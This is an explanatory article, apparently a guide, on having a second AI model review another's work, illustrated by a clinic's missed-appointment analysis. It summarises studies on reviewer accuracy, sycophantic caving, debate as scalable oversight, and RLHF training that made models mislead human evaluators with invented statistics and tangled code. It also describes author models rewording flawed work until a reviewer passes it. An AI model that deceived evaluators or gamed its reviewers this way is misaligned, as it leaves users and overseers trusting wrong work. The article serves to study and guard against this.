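Zhou and colleagues combined this neutral description with four other checks, including rewording the question and asking whether the image contained enough information to answer it. They tested the combination on answers from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL-235B. The AUROC was 82% with GPT-5.4 as the reviewer and 73% when each model reviewed its own answers, so the weakness of self-review isn't confined to small models, though part of that gap reflects GPT-5.4's strength as a reviewer. The neutral description was one of several useful checks, and removing it lowered the score by about 2 points. The researchers also used thousands of answers already marked right or wrong to weight the checks, which a user can't do.

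The manager can still follow the same order. She can first paste in the four numbers and ask what they show and what else someone would need to know to interpret them. She pastes in the analysis only after the reviewer has answered.

### Letting one observation decide

A reviewer may accept an answer without having any reason to reject the alternatives. Jin and colleagues showed this with Phi-4, a small Microsoft model. They took 255 pairs of rival answers to the same question and asked Phi-4 about each answer separately. It accepted both answers in 187 pairs (73%). In 68 of the 255 pairs, one answer was "yes" and the other "no", and Phi-4 accepted both in 63 of these.

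Their remedy, MirageCheck, applies to answers that the reviewer has already accepted. It has three steps:

1. **Contrast.** The model answers the question again without seeing the first answer, which gives a rival. It then sees the two answers but not the image, and writes a neutral question that would tell them apart. For "left lung" and "right lung", this might be "On which side of the chest is the dense patch?"
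2. **Measure.** In a fresh session, the model sees the image and the neutral question, but neither answer. It writes down what it observes.
3. **Bind.** The model gets the written observation and the two answers in random order, with nothing to show which came first. It picks the answer that the observation supports. If it picks the rival, the procedure withdraws the original acceptance.

The second answer serves only to show what to look for and is not counted as a vote. In a test on two of the datasets, counting it as a vote left accuracy unchanged at 63.0%, while letting the observation guide the choice raised accuracy to 64.3%.

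Across the study, MirageCheck reduced the share of wrong answers accepted from 71% to between 40% and 45%. (The paper's results by dataset and by model average to slightly different figures.) It also rejected more right answers. On one dataset, the share of right answers rejected rose from 15% to 31%, while the share of wrong answers accepted fell from 72% to 40%.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, so a coin toss scores 50%. MirageCheck scored 61%, compared with 55% or 56% for the plain verdict and 58% for describing the evidence first. On one of the five datasets, it did not improve balanced accuracy.

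The procedure took about nine requests per answer, but the number of requests doesn't explain the gain. On two datasets, a majority vote over nine plain verdicts accepted 76% of the wrong answers, while MirageCheck accepted 56%. False acceptances rose by 3 percentage points when the model could see both answers as it examined the image in the second step.

These results don't transfer directly to the manager's situation. The six models were small and open, with at most about 8 billion parameters, and all the questions concerned medical images. Five of the models accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points more often on medical images than on a sample of general ones. Apart from the test of authorship, nearly all the experiments used the same model as author and reviewer. The method also depends on the image containing the deciding evidence, but at the clinic, only the manager knows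 some of that evidence.

The idea behind the procedure is easier to reuse than the procedure itself. The manager can ask the reviewer which single fact would help show whether the fall is statistically significant or could be chance. A competent reviewer might ask how many different patients made the 2,000 visits, and the manager can look that up without knowing which answer it will favour.

### Repeated rounds

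Many users will paste the reviewer's objection back to the author model, ask for a revision, and repeat until the reviewer raises no more objections. Jin and colleagues ran such a loop for five turns. In each turn, a fresh session judged the current answer, and the author model received the verdict and explanation before answering again.

Depending on the dataset, 66.9% to 96.0% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong when they were accepted, and the loop corrected only 1.5% to 5.9% of the initially wrong answers. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6% because the loop made more right answers wrong than wrong answers right. With MirageCheck, a better reviewer, accuracy did not fall, but it finished at 41.3%, almost the same as at the start.

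Revising until the reviewer approves selects for work that satisfies the reviewer. Correct work often does, but so does work with errors the reviewer can't see. Suppose the reviewer objects to the sentence "We treat the visits as independent" in the clinic analysis. The author model can fix the problem by asking for patient-level data and redoing the test. It can also add that independence is a standard assumption here, or delete the sentence. Either of these changes gives the reviewer less to object to but leaves the p-value as wrong as before. Deleting the sentence also removes a passage that the manager could have checked.

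The first assumed reviewer objects to 12 of 20 wrong analyses and passes the other 8. Suppose the author properly fixes 4 of the 12 and rewords the rest until the reviewer accepts them. All 20 have now passed, but 16 are still wrong, and a user who looked only at the final verdicts would see no sign of the errors.

Generating new attempts until one passes, which the earlier calculations covered, carries a similar risk. Revision may be worse in one respect, because the author learns from the objection exactly what the reviewer noticed.

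Extra rounds of review can also produce more false alarms. *When Does a Second Model Help?* cites an earlier experiment by Song in which a second round raised false alarms by 62%. A reviewer that has already reported the problems it can find still has to answer when the user asks again, so it may report problems that don't exist.

One round of review and one revision is a reasonable default. The manager should keep the first list of objections and use it to go through the revised analysis, checking whether each change affects the calculation or only the wording. Another round is more useful if it includes something new.

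### Rounds that bring in new evidence

A model can check its own work usefully when it can get new information. Running a program shows whether it crashes, and opening the source of a quotation shows whether the words are there. These results don't depend on the model's earlier judgment, although the model still has to interpret them.

*VeriHarness* tested AI review on long office and programming tasks, with Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8. Each model made ten attempts at a task, and the same model then reviewed them with access to the source files and tools for searching and calculating, but no answer key. In one session, it searched the files for evidence to settle claims on which the attempts disagreed. In a separate session, it tried to refute claims that all the attempts shared. In a third, it used the findings of both to choose the best attempt and correct it.

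An example from the paper shows the difference between the two parts. The task is to find a company's revenue in 2025. Two attempts give 100 million, from a draft report, and a third gives 120 million, from the final report. In the first part, the reviewer finds that the final report replaced the draft, so 120 million is right. In the second part, the reviewer looks up the currency and finds that the amount should be in euros. Comparing the attempts could not have revealed this error, because all three gave the amount in dollars.

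Across five sets of tasks, the average score rose 6.2 points with Gemini (from about 47 to 53) and 6.4 points with Claude (from about 50 to 56). To see where the gain came from, the researchers also compared reviewers that could choose among the ten attempts but not correct them.

| Reviewer that chooses among ten attempts | Gain with Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gain with Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the attempts and scores them | 0.1 | 1.0 |
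| Can also open the files and calculate | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Also has the two-part procedure and checklists | 4.4 | 4.1 |

Access to evidence produced about half of the gain, and knowing what to check produced the rest. In the main experiment, people wrote the reviewer's checklists, which included items such as testing whether a growth rate covers the years in its label.

The same model can give the same answer every time it is asked and still be wrong. On one set of banking, law and consulting tasks, all ten of Claude's attempts agreed on 917 claims, and 34% of the agreed values were wrong. Where the attempts disagreed, at least one was right on 74% of the claims, but the most common answer was right on only 47%.

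The second part of the review never rejected a claim that every attempt got right, but it missed many errors that the attempts shared. In about 70% of those misses, it had checked an earlier, correct step, and the error was in a later one. In a separate experiment, the model studied its failures and wrote its own checklists, which came to include a warning not to treat a matching recalculation as confirmation.

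That warning applies to the clinic analysis. A reviewer that reruns the standard test will get the same p-value as the author, which confirms only the arithmetic.

A user can't easily reproduce the whole method, which uses ten attempts and several sessions per task. But she can use a reviewer that can search, open files and run calculations, and tell it which claims to check using those tools.

### A second model's surprise as a warning signal

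Another approach uses the second model's probabilities instead of asking for its opinion. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Gorbett and Jana give the second model the question and the first model's answer, then measure the probability it assigns to each token of that answer. Low probabilities mean the second model would probably have written something else.

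They call the resulting score cross-model perplexity. For an answer of T tokens, to which the second model gives the probabilities p₁ to p_T, it is

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T) / T)

An answer of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.9 has a perplexity of 1.1. If the second probability is 0.0125, the perplexity is about 9.4. In the paper's example, the first model is asked when the United States entered the Second World War and confidently answers 1942, but the second model gives that year a low probability.

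This score is useful because it can catch errors that the author model is confident about. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, its AUROC averaged 73%, compared with about 60% for the author model's own uncertainty. Results on the other tests were less clear, and on some trivia questions the author model's own uncertainty predicted errors as well or better.

The signal fails when both models make the same mistake, because the second model then also rates the wrong answer as likely. With one pair of models, the signal scored 42% on a trivia test, which is worse than guessing. The signal can also penalise a right answer that is worded unusually. Gorbett and Jana tested only models with at most 8 billion parameters, and in every pair the second model was at least as accurate as the first.

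To use this method, a person needs the probabilities that the second model assigns to text another model wrote. Ordinary chat windows don't show them, and Zhou and colleagues say that developers can't get token probabilities through the programming interfaces for GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini either. In practice, the user has to run an open model on their own or rented hardware, which takes some programming.

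The manager loses little by doing without the surprise score. Comparing the two models' separate answers did as well or better on all four tests, and on the school mathematics problems it scored 90% against the surprise score's 62%. The surprise score does need much less computing, because reading an answer takes less than writing one. That matters to a company checking millions of answers, but not to someone checking one analysis.

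### A short review request

The request below applies these points to the clinic analysis. Nobody has measured how often it catches errors, and the evidence is stronger for some of its lines than for others. The manager sends the first line alone to a different model in a fresh session, waits for the reply, then sends the rest with the analysis.

| Line of the request | Reason |
|---|---|
| "Patients missed 120 of 1,000 visits before a clinic introduced reminders and 90 of 1,000 afterwards. What do these figures show, and what else would you need to know to interpret them?" | The reviewer commits itself on the evidence before it sees an answer. The wording doesn't assume that the reminders worked. |
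| "Here is an analysis of these figures. It may or may not contain errors." | This names no author and doesn't hint at the verdict the manager wants. It also reduces the pressure to find faults. |
| "Check whether the facts and numbers are right, whether any parts contradict each other, whether the conclusion would hold in a real clinic, whether a reader could misunderstand it, and whether anything important is missing." | These are the five checks in the review prompt from *Cross-Context Review*. The last one asks directly about omissions, which reviewers often overlook. |
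| "For each problem, quote the passage, say what is wrong with it, and describe a check that I could do without knowing statistics." | An objection to a particular passage is easier to confirm or dismiss than a general complaint. |
| "Where you can calculate something or open a source, do so, and show me the result." | New evidence can correct a belief that both models share. |
| "List separately anything you could not check and any questions that only I can answer." | This keeps missing information apart from errors. It also gives the reviewer a place to ask whether anything else changed at the clinic. |
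| "If you find no problems, say so, and tell me what you checked." | The reviewer has an acceptable alternative to inventing faults, and the manager can see that a review took place. |

If the analysis passes, the manager can try the test that Phi-4 failed. She makes a copy with the opposite conclusion, "no evidence of a fall", and sends it to the same reviewer in another fresh session, with the same instructions. If the copy also passes, she should disregard both passes.

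## How people act on a second AI opinion

A good review helps only if the user responds to it correctly. If the manager dismisses a sound objection, the error stays in her analysis, and if she accepts a mistaken one, she throws away correct work. Researchers who study AI advice use *over-reliance* to mean following an AI's answer when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* to mean rejecting it when it is right. With two models, a user who accepts a mistaken objection does both, over-relying on the reviewer and under-relying on the model that did the work.

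The number of right decisions, meaning right analyses used or wrong ones rejected, depends on how the user responds to the reviewer's objections. Take the first reviewer assumed in the earlier calculations. Out of 100 analyses, 20 are wrong, and the reviewer objects to 12 of those and to 16 of the right ones.

| What the user does | Wrong analyses she uses | Right analyses she rejects | Right decisions |
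|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reviewer | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Rejects every analysis the reviewer objects to | 8 | 16 | 76 |
| Recognises half of the false alarms and accepts all other objections | 8 | 8 | 84 |

A user who rejects every analysis this reviewer objects to makes fewer right decisions than one who never reads the review, because most of the objections are false alarms. Rejecting them all avoids 12 wrong analyses but discards 16 right ones, so it is still the better policy if using a wrong analysis is more than about 1.3 times as harmful as losing a right one. To do better than either policy, the user has to tell some false alarms from real errors, which non-experts find hardest.

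### Second opinions on film reviews

In *Does More Advice Help?*, Zhuoran Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) ran three preregistered experiments on how people use a second opinion. Online workers read 20 film reviews and decided whether each was positive or negative. An AI model gave its verdict on every review and was right on 15.

In the first experiment, some of the 428 participants saw only the AI's verdict. Others also saw the verdict of another worker, who agreed with the AI on about 77%, 51% or 30% of the reviews, depending on the group. In all three groups, over-reliance on the AI fell and under-reliance rose.

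The two effects roughly cancelled out. In the group whose second opinions usually agreed with the AI, over-reliance fell by 12 percentage points and under-reliance rose by 6. But the AI was wrong on only five of the twenty reviews, so each person made on average about 0.6 fewer mistakes on those five and 0.9 more on the fifteen it got right. Accuracy did not change significantly in any group.

Zhuoran Lu and colleagues infer that always showing a second opinion is more likely to lower accuracy when the first AI is good. With changes of 12 and 6 points, the gains and losses would cancel out if the first AI were right about two thirds of the time. Current models are probably right much more often than that on most of the ordinary questions people check, though the sizes of the two changes would also vary by task.

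Participants seem to have reacted to disagreement regardless of which opinion was right. When the second opinion contradicted the AI, the odds that a participant followed the AI were 2.5 to 4 times lower than without a second opinion. The drop was about as large when the AI was right as when it was wrong. When the second opinion agreed with the AI, participants were no more likely to follow the AI than without a second opinion.

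The second experiment, with 516 people, tested whether the source of the second opinion mattered. The researchers told some participants that it came from another worker, and others that it came from another AI trained with a different algorithm. The label made no significant difference to how people relied on the first AI. Under-reliance rose in all four groups that saw second opinions, and accuracy fell significantly in two of them. Human workers had also written the opinions labeled as AI, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a real second model shares some of the first one's mistakes.

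The third experiment had 336 participants in three groups, two of which could press a button to request a second opinion. Under-reliance still rose overall among people who had the button. Because only 34% to 39% of them ever pressed it, the researchers also compared those who did with similar people who had no button. Among the 31 people whose second opinions usually agreed with the AI, over-reliance was 47%, compared with 61% for similar people without the button, and under-reliance did not rise significantly. Their accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for those without the button, a difference that could easily be chance. Under-reliance did rise among the 44 people whose second opinions usually disagreed with the AI.

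This is weak support for asking only when in doubt, because the comparison was exploratory and the people who requested second opinions were only slightly better than chance at choosing when to ask. In one group, they requested an opinion on 51% of the reviews that the AI got wrong and 47% of those it got right. In the other, the figures were 43% and 37%. Someone who can't judge the work would probably choose even less well, so they may do better to decide when to ask based on how much harm a mistake would do them.

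Unlike the clinic manager, the participants could weigh the two verdicts against their own opinion, because anyone who reads a film review can judge whether the writer liked the film. It is less clear how much they did this. The median participant finished the whole first experiment in 176 seconds, although the 20 reviews came to at least 5,600 words. Many participants must have skimmed, which left them little to go on except whether the two verdicts matched.

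### When the second opinion gives reasons

The second opinions on the film reviews were one-word verdicts. A critique gives the user more information, and the early study by Saunders and colleagues suggests that people can use it well, at least when they have the material to check it.

In one study, evaluators read a passage, such as a short story or a news article, and a summary of one aspect of it. They then listed as many faults in the summary as they could find. Some worked alone, while others saw eight critiques from a model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. The assisted evaluators found about 50% more faults. They found at least one fault in 78% of the summaries written by a model, compared with 54% for people working alone.

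The evaluators might have raised more objections only because they accepted whatever the model claimed. To test this, people wrote summaries with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot, and later checked whether the evaluators had found it. Evaluators found the planted flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with the model's critiques, so they still missed more than half of the flaws with help. The writers considered 71% of the assisted evaluators' objections valid, compared with 73% for evaluators working alone. The critiques therefore helped people find more real faults without making them noticeably more gullible.

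The evaluators had the passage in front of them and could check a critique's claims against it. Like the programmers who worked with CriticGPT, they could judge an objection once someone had raised it. The manager can do the same for the percentage error, but not for the statistical test. The tasks were also easy enough for the evaluators to do alone in about ten minutes.

Saunders and colleagues also tested whether a model can explain every flaw it can detect. They had a model write two answers to the same question, then chose between them in two ways. The first used the model's yes-or-no judgment of whether each answer contained flaws. The second used the model's written critiques, with a person deciding how serious each objection was. If using the yes-or-no judgments leads to better choices, those judgments must reflect something the critiques leave out.

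The yes-or-no judgment picked better answers than the critiques for summaries and the 3-SAT puzzles, but the critiques did better for six-digit addition and a set of reading-comprehension questions. The gap on summaries did not appear to shrink with larger models. Part of that gap may exist because a model could recognise a careless author's writing style and mark the summary down without finding any particular fault.

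These were 2022 models, and the size of the gap today is unknown. Still, the gap suggests an easy precaution, which is to ask the reviewer to estimate the chance that the work is right as well as list its faults. If the reviewer lists no faults but puts the chance at 60%, the manager should treat the question as open.

### Treating agreement as proof

Two models that agree are more likely to be right than one model alone, but people can give that agreement too much weight. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) measured this with 348 people. Each made 50 predictions of one kind: whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet the other person again. Participants gave an answer, saw the predictions and explanations of one, three or five AI advisers, and then gave a final answer.

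Before seeing any advice, participants were right 64% of the time on average. Three advisers improved final accuracy more than one did on two of the three tasks. On the income task, for example, people with one adviser were right 70.6% of the time, and people with three were right 73.7%. Five advisers did not improve final accuracy significantly more than one did on any task.

The more important result for a user comes from cases where the participant initially disagreed with the panel of three. Each figure below is an average over participants.

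| Task | Kept a right answer when all three AIs were wrong | Kept a right answer when two of the three were wrong | Switched to a right answer that all three gave | Switched to a right answer that two of the three gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

People were much more willing to follow a unanimous panel than a divided one, whether the panel was right or wrong. Following unanimous advice was often sensible, because it was usually accurate. But when all three advisers made the same mistake, most people gave up an answer that had been right. Unanimous advice also generally left participants more confident.

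People switched to a five-adviser panel's prediction about reoffending 67% of the time when the advisers all agreed, but only 38% of the time when one disagreed. For predictions about dating, a single dissenter reduced the rate from 65% to 42%. When the panel split three to two, accuracy did not improve significantly on any task, and some participants said that conflicting advice confused them.

The advisers in this experiment were decision trees rather than language models. A decision tree is a simple flowchart that a computer learns from data, and Tsuchiya and Baba had GPT-4o turn each tree's reasoning into an explanation. Each tree was right on 35 of the 50 cases. The participants lived in Asia and judged American records from as far back as 1994, so they had little expertise. In that respect they were closer to the manager than the people reading film reviews were.

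Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, put each of 127 people from the UK and US in a group chat with three GPT-4o agents. Each person discussed one factual statement and one question of values, and reported their opinion and confidence before and after each of four rounds. For some people, all three agents argued against them throughout. For others, one agent argued against them and two took their side. For a third group, two agents began on their side but switched, one after the other, in the later rounds.

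On the factual statements, people facing three opponents changed their opinions fastest and furthest. Halfway through, they were more confident than people facing one opponent. In the group whose supporters changed sides, confidence rose later but ended higher than in the group with one opponent. Lee and Lee suggest that watching a group gradually come to agree can feel like accumulating evidence, even when nobody has added any.

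The agents' agreement was no evidence about the facts, because all three were the same model and the researchers had assigned their positions, but it still swayed people. The study measured changes of opinion, not accuracy, so it can't show how often people ended up wrong. People facing one opponent also had two supporters, which is enough to explain why they changed their minds more slowly, whether or not dissent made them think harder.

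Some participants did question the agreement. A few dismissed the supporting agents as "yes-men" and gave more weight to the one that disagreed. Others became suspicious when the agents repeated each other or changed sides without explanation, and held more firmly to their original view. Like trust, suspicion can be mistaken, because a repetitive objection may still be correct.

Repetition from a single model can have a similar effect. In a small exploratory study, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants used ChatGPT to answer questions and could then ask it more questions. They changed their answers in only 3 of 47 cases, and their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. Some still became more confident, and one reason they gave was that ChatGPT had repeated its answer. A model can repeat a wrong answer almost every time, as the earlier GPQA results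 show.

Before counting how many models agree, the user should check what their agreement is based on. If three models approve the clinic's p-value but all ran the standard test on 2,000 visits, the manager has the same calculation repeated three times. If one of them instead worked from a list of patients and reached a similar result, that would add some evidence. She can find out by asking each model which figures and assumptions its answer depends on.

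### Siding with the more convincing model

When two models disagree, a user who can't judge the content may choose the answer that reads better. Clear writing is a poor guide, because training can make a model's answers more convincing without making them more correct. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with small models trained using RLHF, a common method.

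OpenAI trained CriticGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns to produce answers that people rate highly. If the raters overlook certain errors, the model can get high ratings by making those errors instead of being right.

The study compared each model before and after this training. In the reading test, 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or students, had three minutes to decide whether the model had chosen the right one of two answers about a long passage. In the programming test, 10 computing or electronics students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on their own examples. Nobody told the evaluators whether the work came from before or after the training.

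| Test | Wrong work that people approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, trained on ratings of similar answers | 41% | 65% |
| Reading, trained on general chatbot preferences | 47% | 70% |
| Programming | 30% | 48% |

The models' answers were barely more correct after training, yet people approved them more often. In one version of the reading test, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time after the models were trained, which is worse than chance. They weren't putting in less effort, since they spent slightly longer on the programs and wrote slightly more tests than before.

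After training, the models' mistakes were harder to see. In the reading test, a model might invent authoritative-sounding statistics, or argue consistently for a wrong answer where the earlier version had contradicted itself. Wrong programs became more tangled, so evaluators relied on a few simple tests instead of following the logic, and the programs often passed. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for actually being correct, the models misled people far less often. This suggests that the cause was the imperfect ratings, not training in general.

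The models were small, the evaluators had little time, and current developers' training may differ, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's products. The evaluators also judged one answer at a time, whereas people in the debate experiments described in the next section choose between models that argue for different answers. Still, the result means that better writing is not a good reason to side with a reply, because invented evidence and smooth arguments were what made the wrong answers convincing.

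A critique can mislead in the same way. "The analysis ignores clustering and is therefore invalid" sounds more expert than "some patients may appear more than once", but the plainer sentence describes something the manager can look up. To reduce the effect of style, a user can make a short list of each model's claims, without compliments, reassurance or technical vocabulary, and compare the lists.

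Choosing the newer model is a more reasonable habit, because newer models are often more accurate, though none of the experiments above tests how strongly people prefer them. Suppose the newer model is right 90% of the time and the older one 80%, and their errors are independent. Suppose also that when both are wrong, they give the same answer one time in three. They then disagree on about 27% of questions. The newer model is right in 66% of those disagreements, the older one in 29%, and neither in 5%, so a user who always sides with the newer model is wrong in about a third of them. The odds may also be quite different on the user's subject, since a model that is better overall can be worse at one kind of task.

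*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that people can learn from experience which model to trust, but only if somebody tells them the right answers. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. Students had scored 47% on these questions in a preliminary test, no better than guessing. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an AI adviser, which argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned it.

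When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they came to follow a consistently right adviser 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the consistently right adviser persuaded them 38% of the time and the consistently wrong one 48%. Jones and colleagues treat the last two figures as equal, so participants apparently learned nothing useful about either adviser. Trust tended to start high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes.

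The experiments used one adviser at a time, but a user who consults two models and never learns which was right has the same difficulty. After a year of cross-checking, the manager may feel strongly that one model is the better reviewer, but that feeling may come mostly from how it writes. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion. Conversations were also much more persuasive than a bare statement of the adviser's answer, so the manager should read the reviewer's objections and note which ones she can check before arguing with it.

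She can get some of the missing feedback from the planted-error test described earlier, which works because she already knows where the errors are. She can also record each disagreement, which model she sided with and why, then add the outcome if an accountant, a statistician or later events settle it. Even a short record would show her whether the model she usually sides with is usually right.

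## Settling a disagreement between the models

The manager now has a dispute she can't judge. According to the reviewer model, the p-value of 0.03 is too small because the analysis treats 2,000 visits as independent even though patients come back. According to the author model, each appointment is a separate chance to attend, and the test is the standard one for comparing two proportions. Both arguments are fluent, and the test is indeed standard. She can challenge the author model again, have the two models debate, consult a third model, check something outside the models, or ask a statistician.

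### Pressing the author model

Pasting the objection back to the author model takes a minute, and if the model made a mistake, it may identify it and redo the work. But it may also accept an objection that is wrong.

Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, measured both effects. Four small open models answered multiple-choice questions and then received the same challenge whether they had been right or wrong: "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Lee counted the share of right answers that a model abandoned (the cave rate, k) and the share of wrong answers that it put right (the correction rate, c). If the model starts with accuracy a, the challenge changes its accuracy by

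(1 − a)c − ak

which is positive only when a is below c/(c + k).

One of the models, Qwen3-4B, abandoned 13.6% of its right answers when challenged on a broad test of knowledge and corrected 43.2% of its wrong ones. At those rates, a challenge raises accuracy only if the model starts below 76%. Qwen3-4B started at 66%, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. A model with the same rates that started at 80% would abandon 11 right answers in every 100 questions and correct only 9 wrong ones. The rates vary with the questions. On an easier science test, Qwen3-4B started at 86% but abandoned only 3.6% of its right answers, and its accuracy still rose.

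In those runs, the model had room to reason before it answered again. When Lee limited the reply to 96 tokens, the correction rate on the knowledge test fell to 12.3% and the gain disappeared. *Not One Belief* (2026) found no such gain from challenges without any content, which turned right answers into wrong ones but did not correct answers that were already wrong.

A critique is more likely than "Are you sure?" to change a model's answer because it makes a claim. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), "Are you sure?" changed between 4% and 11% of answers, while false counter-claims turned between 13% and 27.5% of right judgments into wrong ones. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) tested something closer to what the manager would be doing, by giving models a wrong answer to each exercise with different kinds of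 justification. A mistaken solution that another model had written in an earlier test was by far the most disruptive kind, and every model did worse.

Earlier certainty doesn't make the model that wrote the answer much less likely to give in to an objection either. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested open models at successive stages of training. When an objection named an alternative answer, most of the models that had been through the later stages gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

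A concession is still some evidence of a mistake, because *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found that models give way more often when their first answer was wrong. But the manager should pay attention to whether the author changes its answer, and much less to how politely it replies. One of Lee's models opened about 80% of its replies with an apology or a phrase such as "You're right", yet it abandoned only about 20% of its right answers.

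A neutral request gives the author less reason to give in: "Another reader made this objection. It may be right or wrong. Work through it, then tell me whether the result changes, and show the calculation." If the author replies with a new calculation, the manager can check it, but she learns little from an apology and a different p-value.

### Why a weaker judge might settle a debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the idea of letting two models argue in front of someone who knows less than they do, as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Each system states an answer, then the two take turns making short statements. A person decides which gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards each system for winning.

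The proposal rests on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In the paper's example, two systems debate where a traveller should go on holiday. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which is warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an express service takes two weeks. The traveller didn't know about the express service and couldn't have listed every consideration, but they can judge this last point. A full comparison would cover hundreds of considerations, while a debate between strong opponents covers only the line of argument where each side has its best chance of winning.

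Irving and colleagues also give a mathematical version, in which the judge can do only quick calculations. Suppose one debater claims to know how many prime numbers there are below a million, and the other disputes the figure. The first must give a separate count for each half of the range. If the total is false, at least one of these counts is false, and the opponent says which. They keep halving the disputed range, and after about 20 steps they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test without having to count the primes. In theory, perfect debaters could settle a very large class of problems this way, called PSPACE, which includes far more than the judge could solve or even check alone.

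The argument depends on an honest debater who can find the flaw and a judge who can decide the final step. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) pointed out that the original version of debate could require an impossibly long computation from the honest debater, and they designed versions that avoid this. The argument also depends on evidence that nobody can fake. As Irving and colleagues note, two systems can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody shows the coin.

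A user can apply the halving trick. The manager can ask both models for their intermediate results and look for the first line on which they differ, rather than ask which model is right overall. In her case, both models agree on the 12%, the 9% and the formula for the standard test. They disagree only about whether 2,000 visits count as 2,000 separate pieces of evidence.

### What happened when people and models judged debates

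The first experiments with people were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired writers to argue for the right and the wrong answer to questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. Each argument came with short extracts from the story. The 194 judges had 90 seconds with the story, too little to read it properly. The extracts made them more accurate, but adding the arguments didn't help further.

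One possible reason was that neither argument included a rebuttal of the other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues therefore added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), and gave selected judges up to five minutes for each decision. Judges were right 74.8% of the time with the extracts alone and 72.2% of the time when they also saw the arguments and counter-arguments, a difference that was not statistically significant.

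*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) got a better result by hiding the story from the judge. The debaters, many of them from New York University's debating team, could read the story and quote from it, and the software marked genuine quotations so that nobody could invent one. Judges were right in 84% of debates, compared with 74% when they heard from a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate no longer had an advantage (78% for debate, 80% for the single adviser). GPT-4 quoted less, repeated its quotations, and seldom engaged with its opponent's points.

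Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got debate between models to work in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Again the judges couldn't see the story, and a tool confirmed whether each quotation appeared in it. The debaters wrote up to 16 versions of each argument and used the one that another model rated most persuasive. People judging these debates were right 88% of the time, and model judges 76%. Judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a single adviser was. That is a fair reason to have another model argue the opposing side whenever one model argues well.

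*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) then tested debate with models as judges on nine kinds of task, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Debate beat the single adviser on all nine. Compared with a judge answering alone, debate helped on the tasks where only the debaters could read a source article, but gave little or no advantage on most of the others. Letting the judge read the article worked better than debate.

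| Experiment | What the judge could see | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | The story for up to five minutes, and extracts | 75% (no arguments) | 72% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Confirmed quotations only | 74% (single adviser) | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | Confirmed quotations only | 80% (single adviser) | 78% |
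| Khan and colleagues, people as judges | Confirmed quotations only | 60% (no help), 78% (single adviser) | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, models as judges | Confirmed quotations only | 48% (no help), 54% (single adviser) | 76% |

The results differ largely because the experiments gave judges different information to start with. Khan's unaided judges saw only a question and two answers, so some of the rise from 60% to 88% comes from the quotations. Parrish's comparison group already had the extracts, and the arguments added nothing. The quotations can't explain the whole rise in Khan's experiment, because the single adviser could also quote the story, and adding an opponent still raised accuracy by another 10 points. But Khan and colleagues limit their findings to debates with verified evidence, noting that without it, the debater on the wrong side could make up a different story.

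The clinic reverses the arrangement used in the successful experiments, where the debaters had facts that the judge lacked. Here both models see the same four numbers, and only the judge has the appointment book.

### Newer debate experiments

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested people on scientific and technical subjects they were unlikely to know, with no hidden text. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three short turns for each. By design, about half of the judges started with a mistaken belief about the subject. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, whereas accuracy with a single adviser was about 50%. The improvement from debate is real, but guessing between the two answers would give 50%. In a pool that also included people who later discussed the debate in groups, 61% of all judgments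 were right, compared with 74% of those made with at least 75% confidence.

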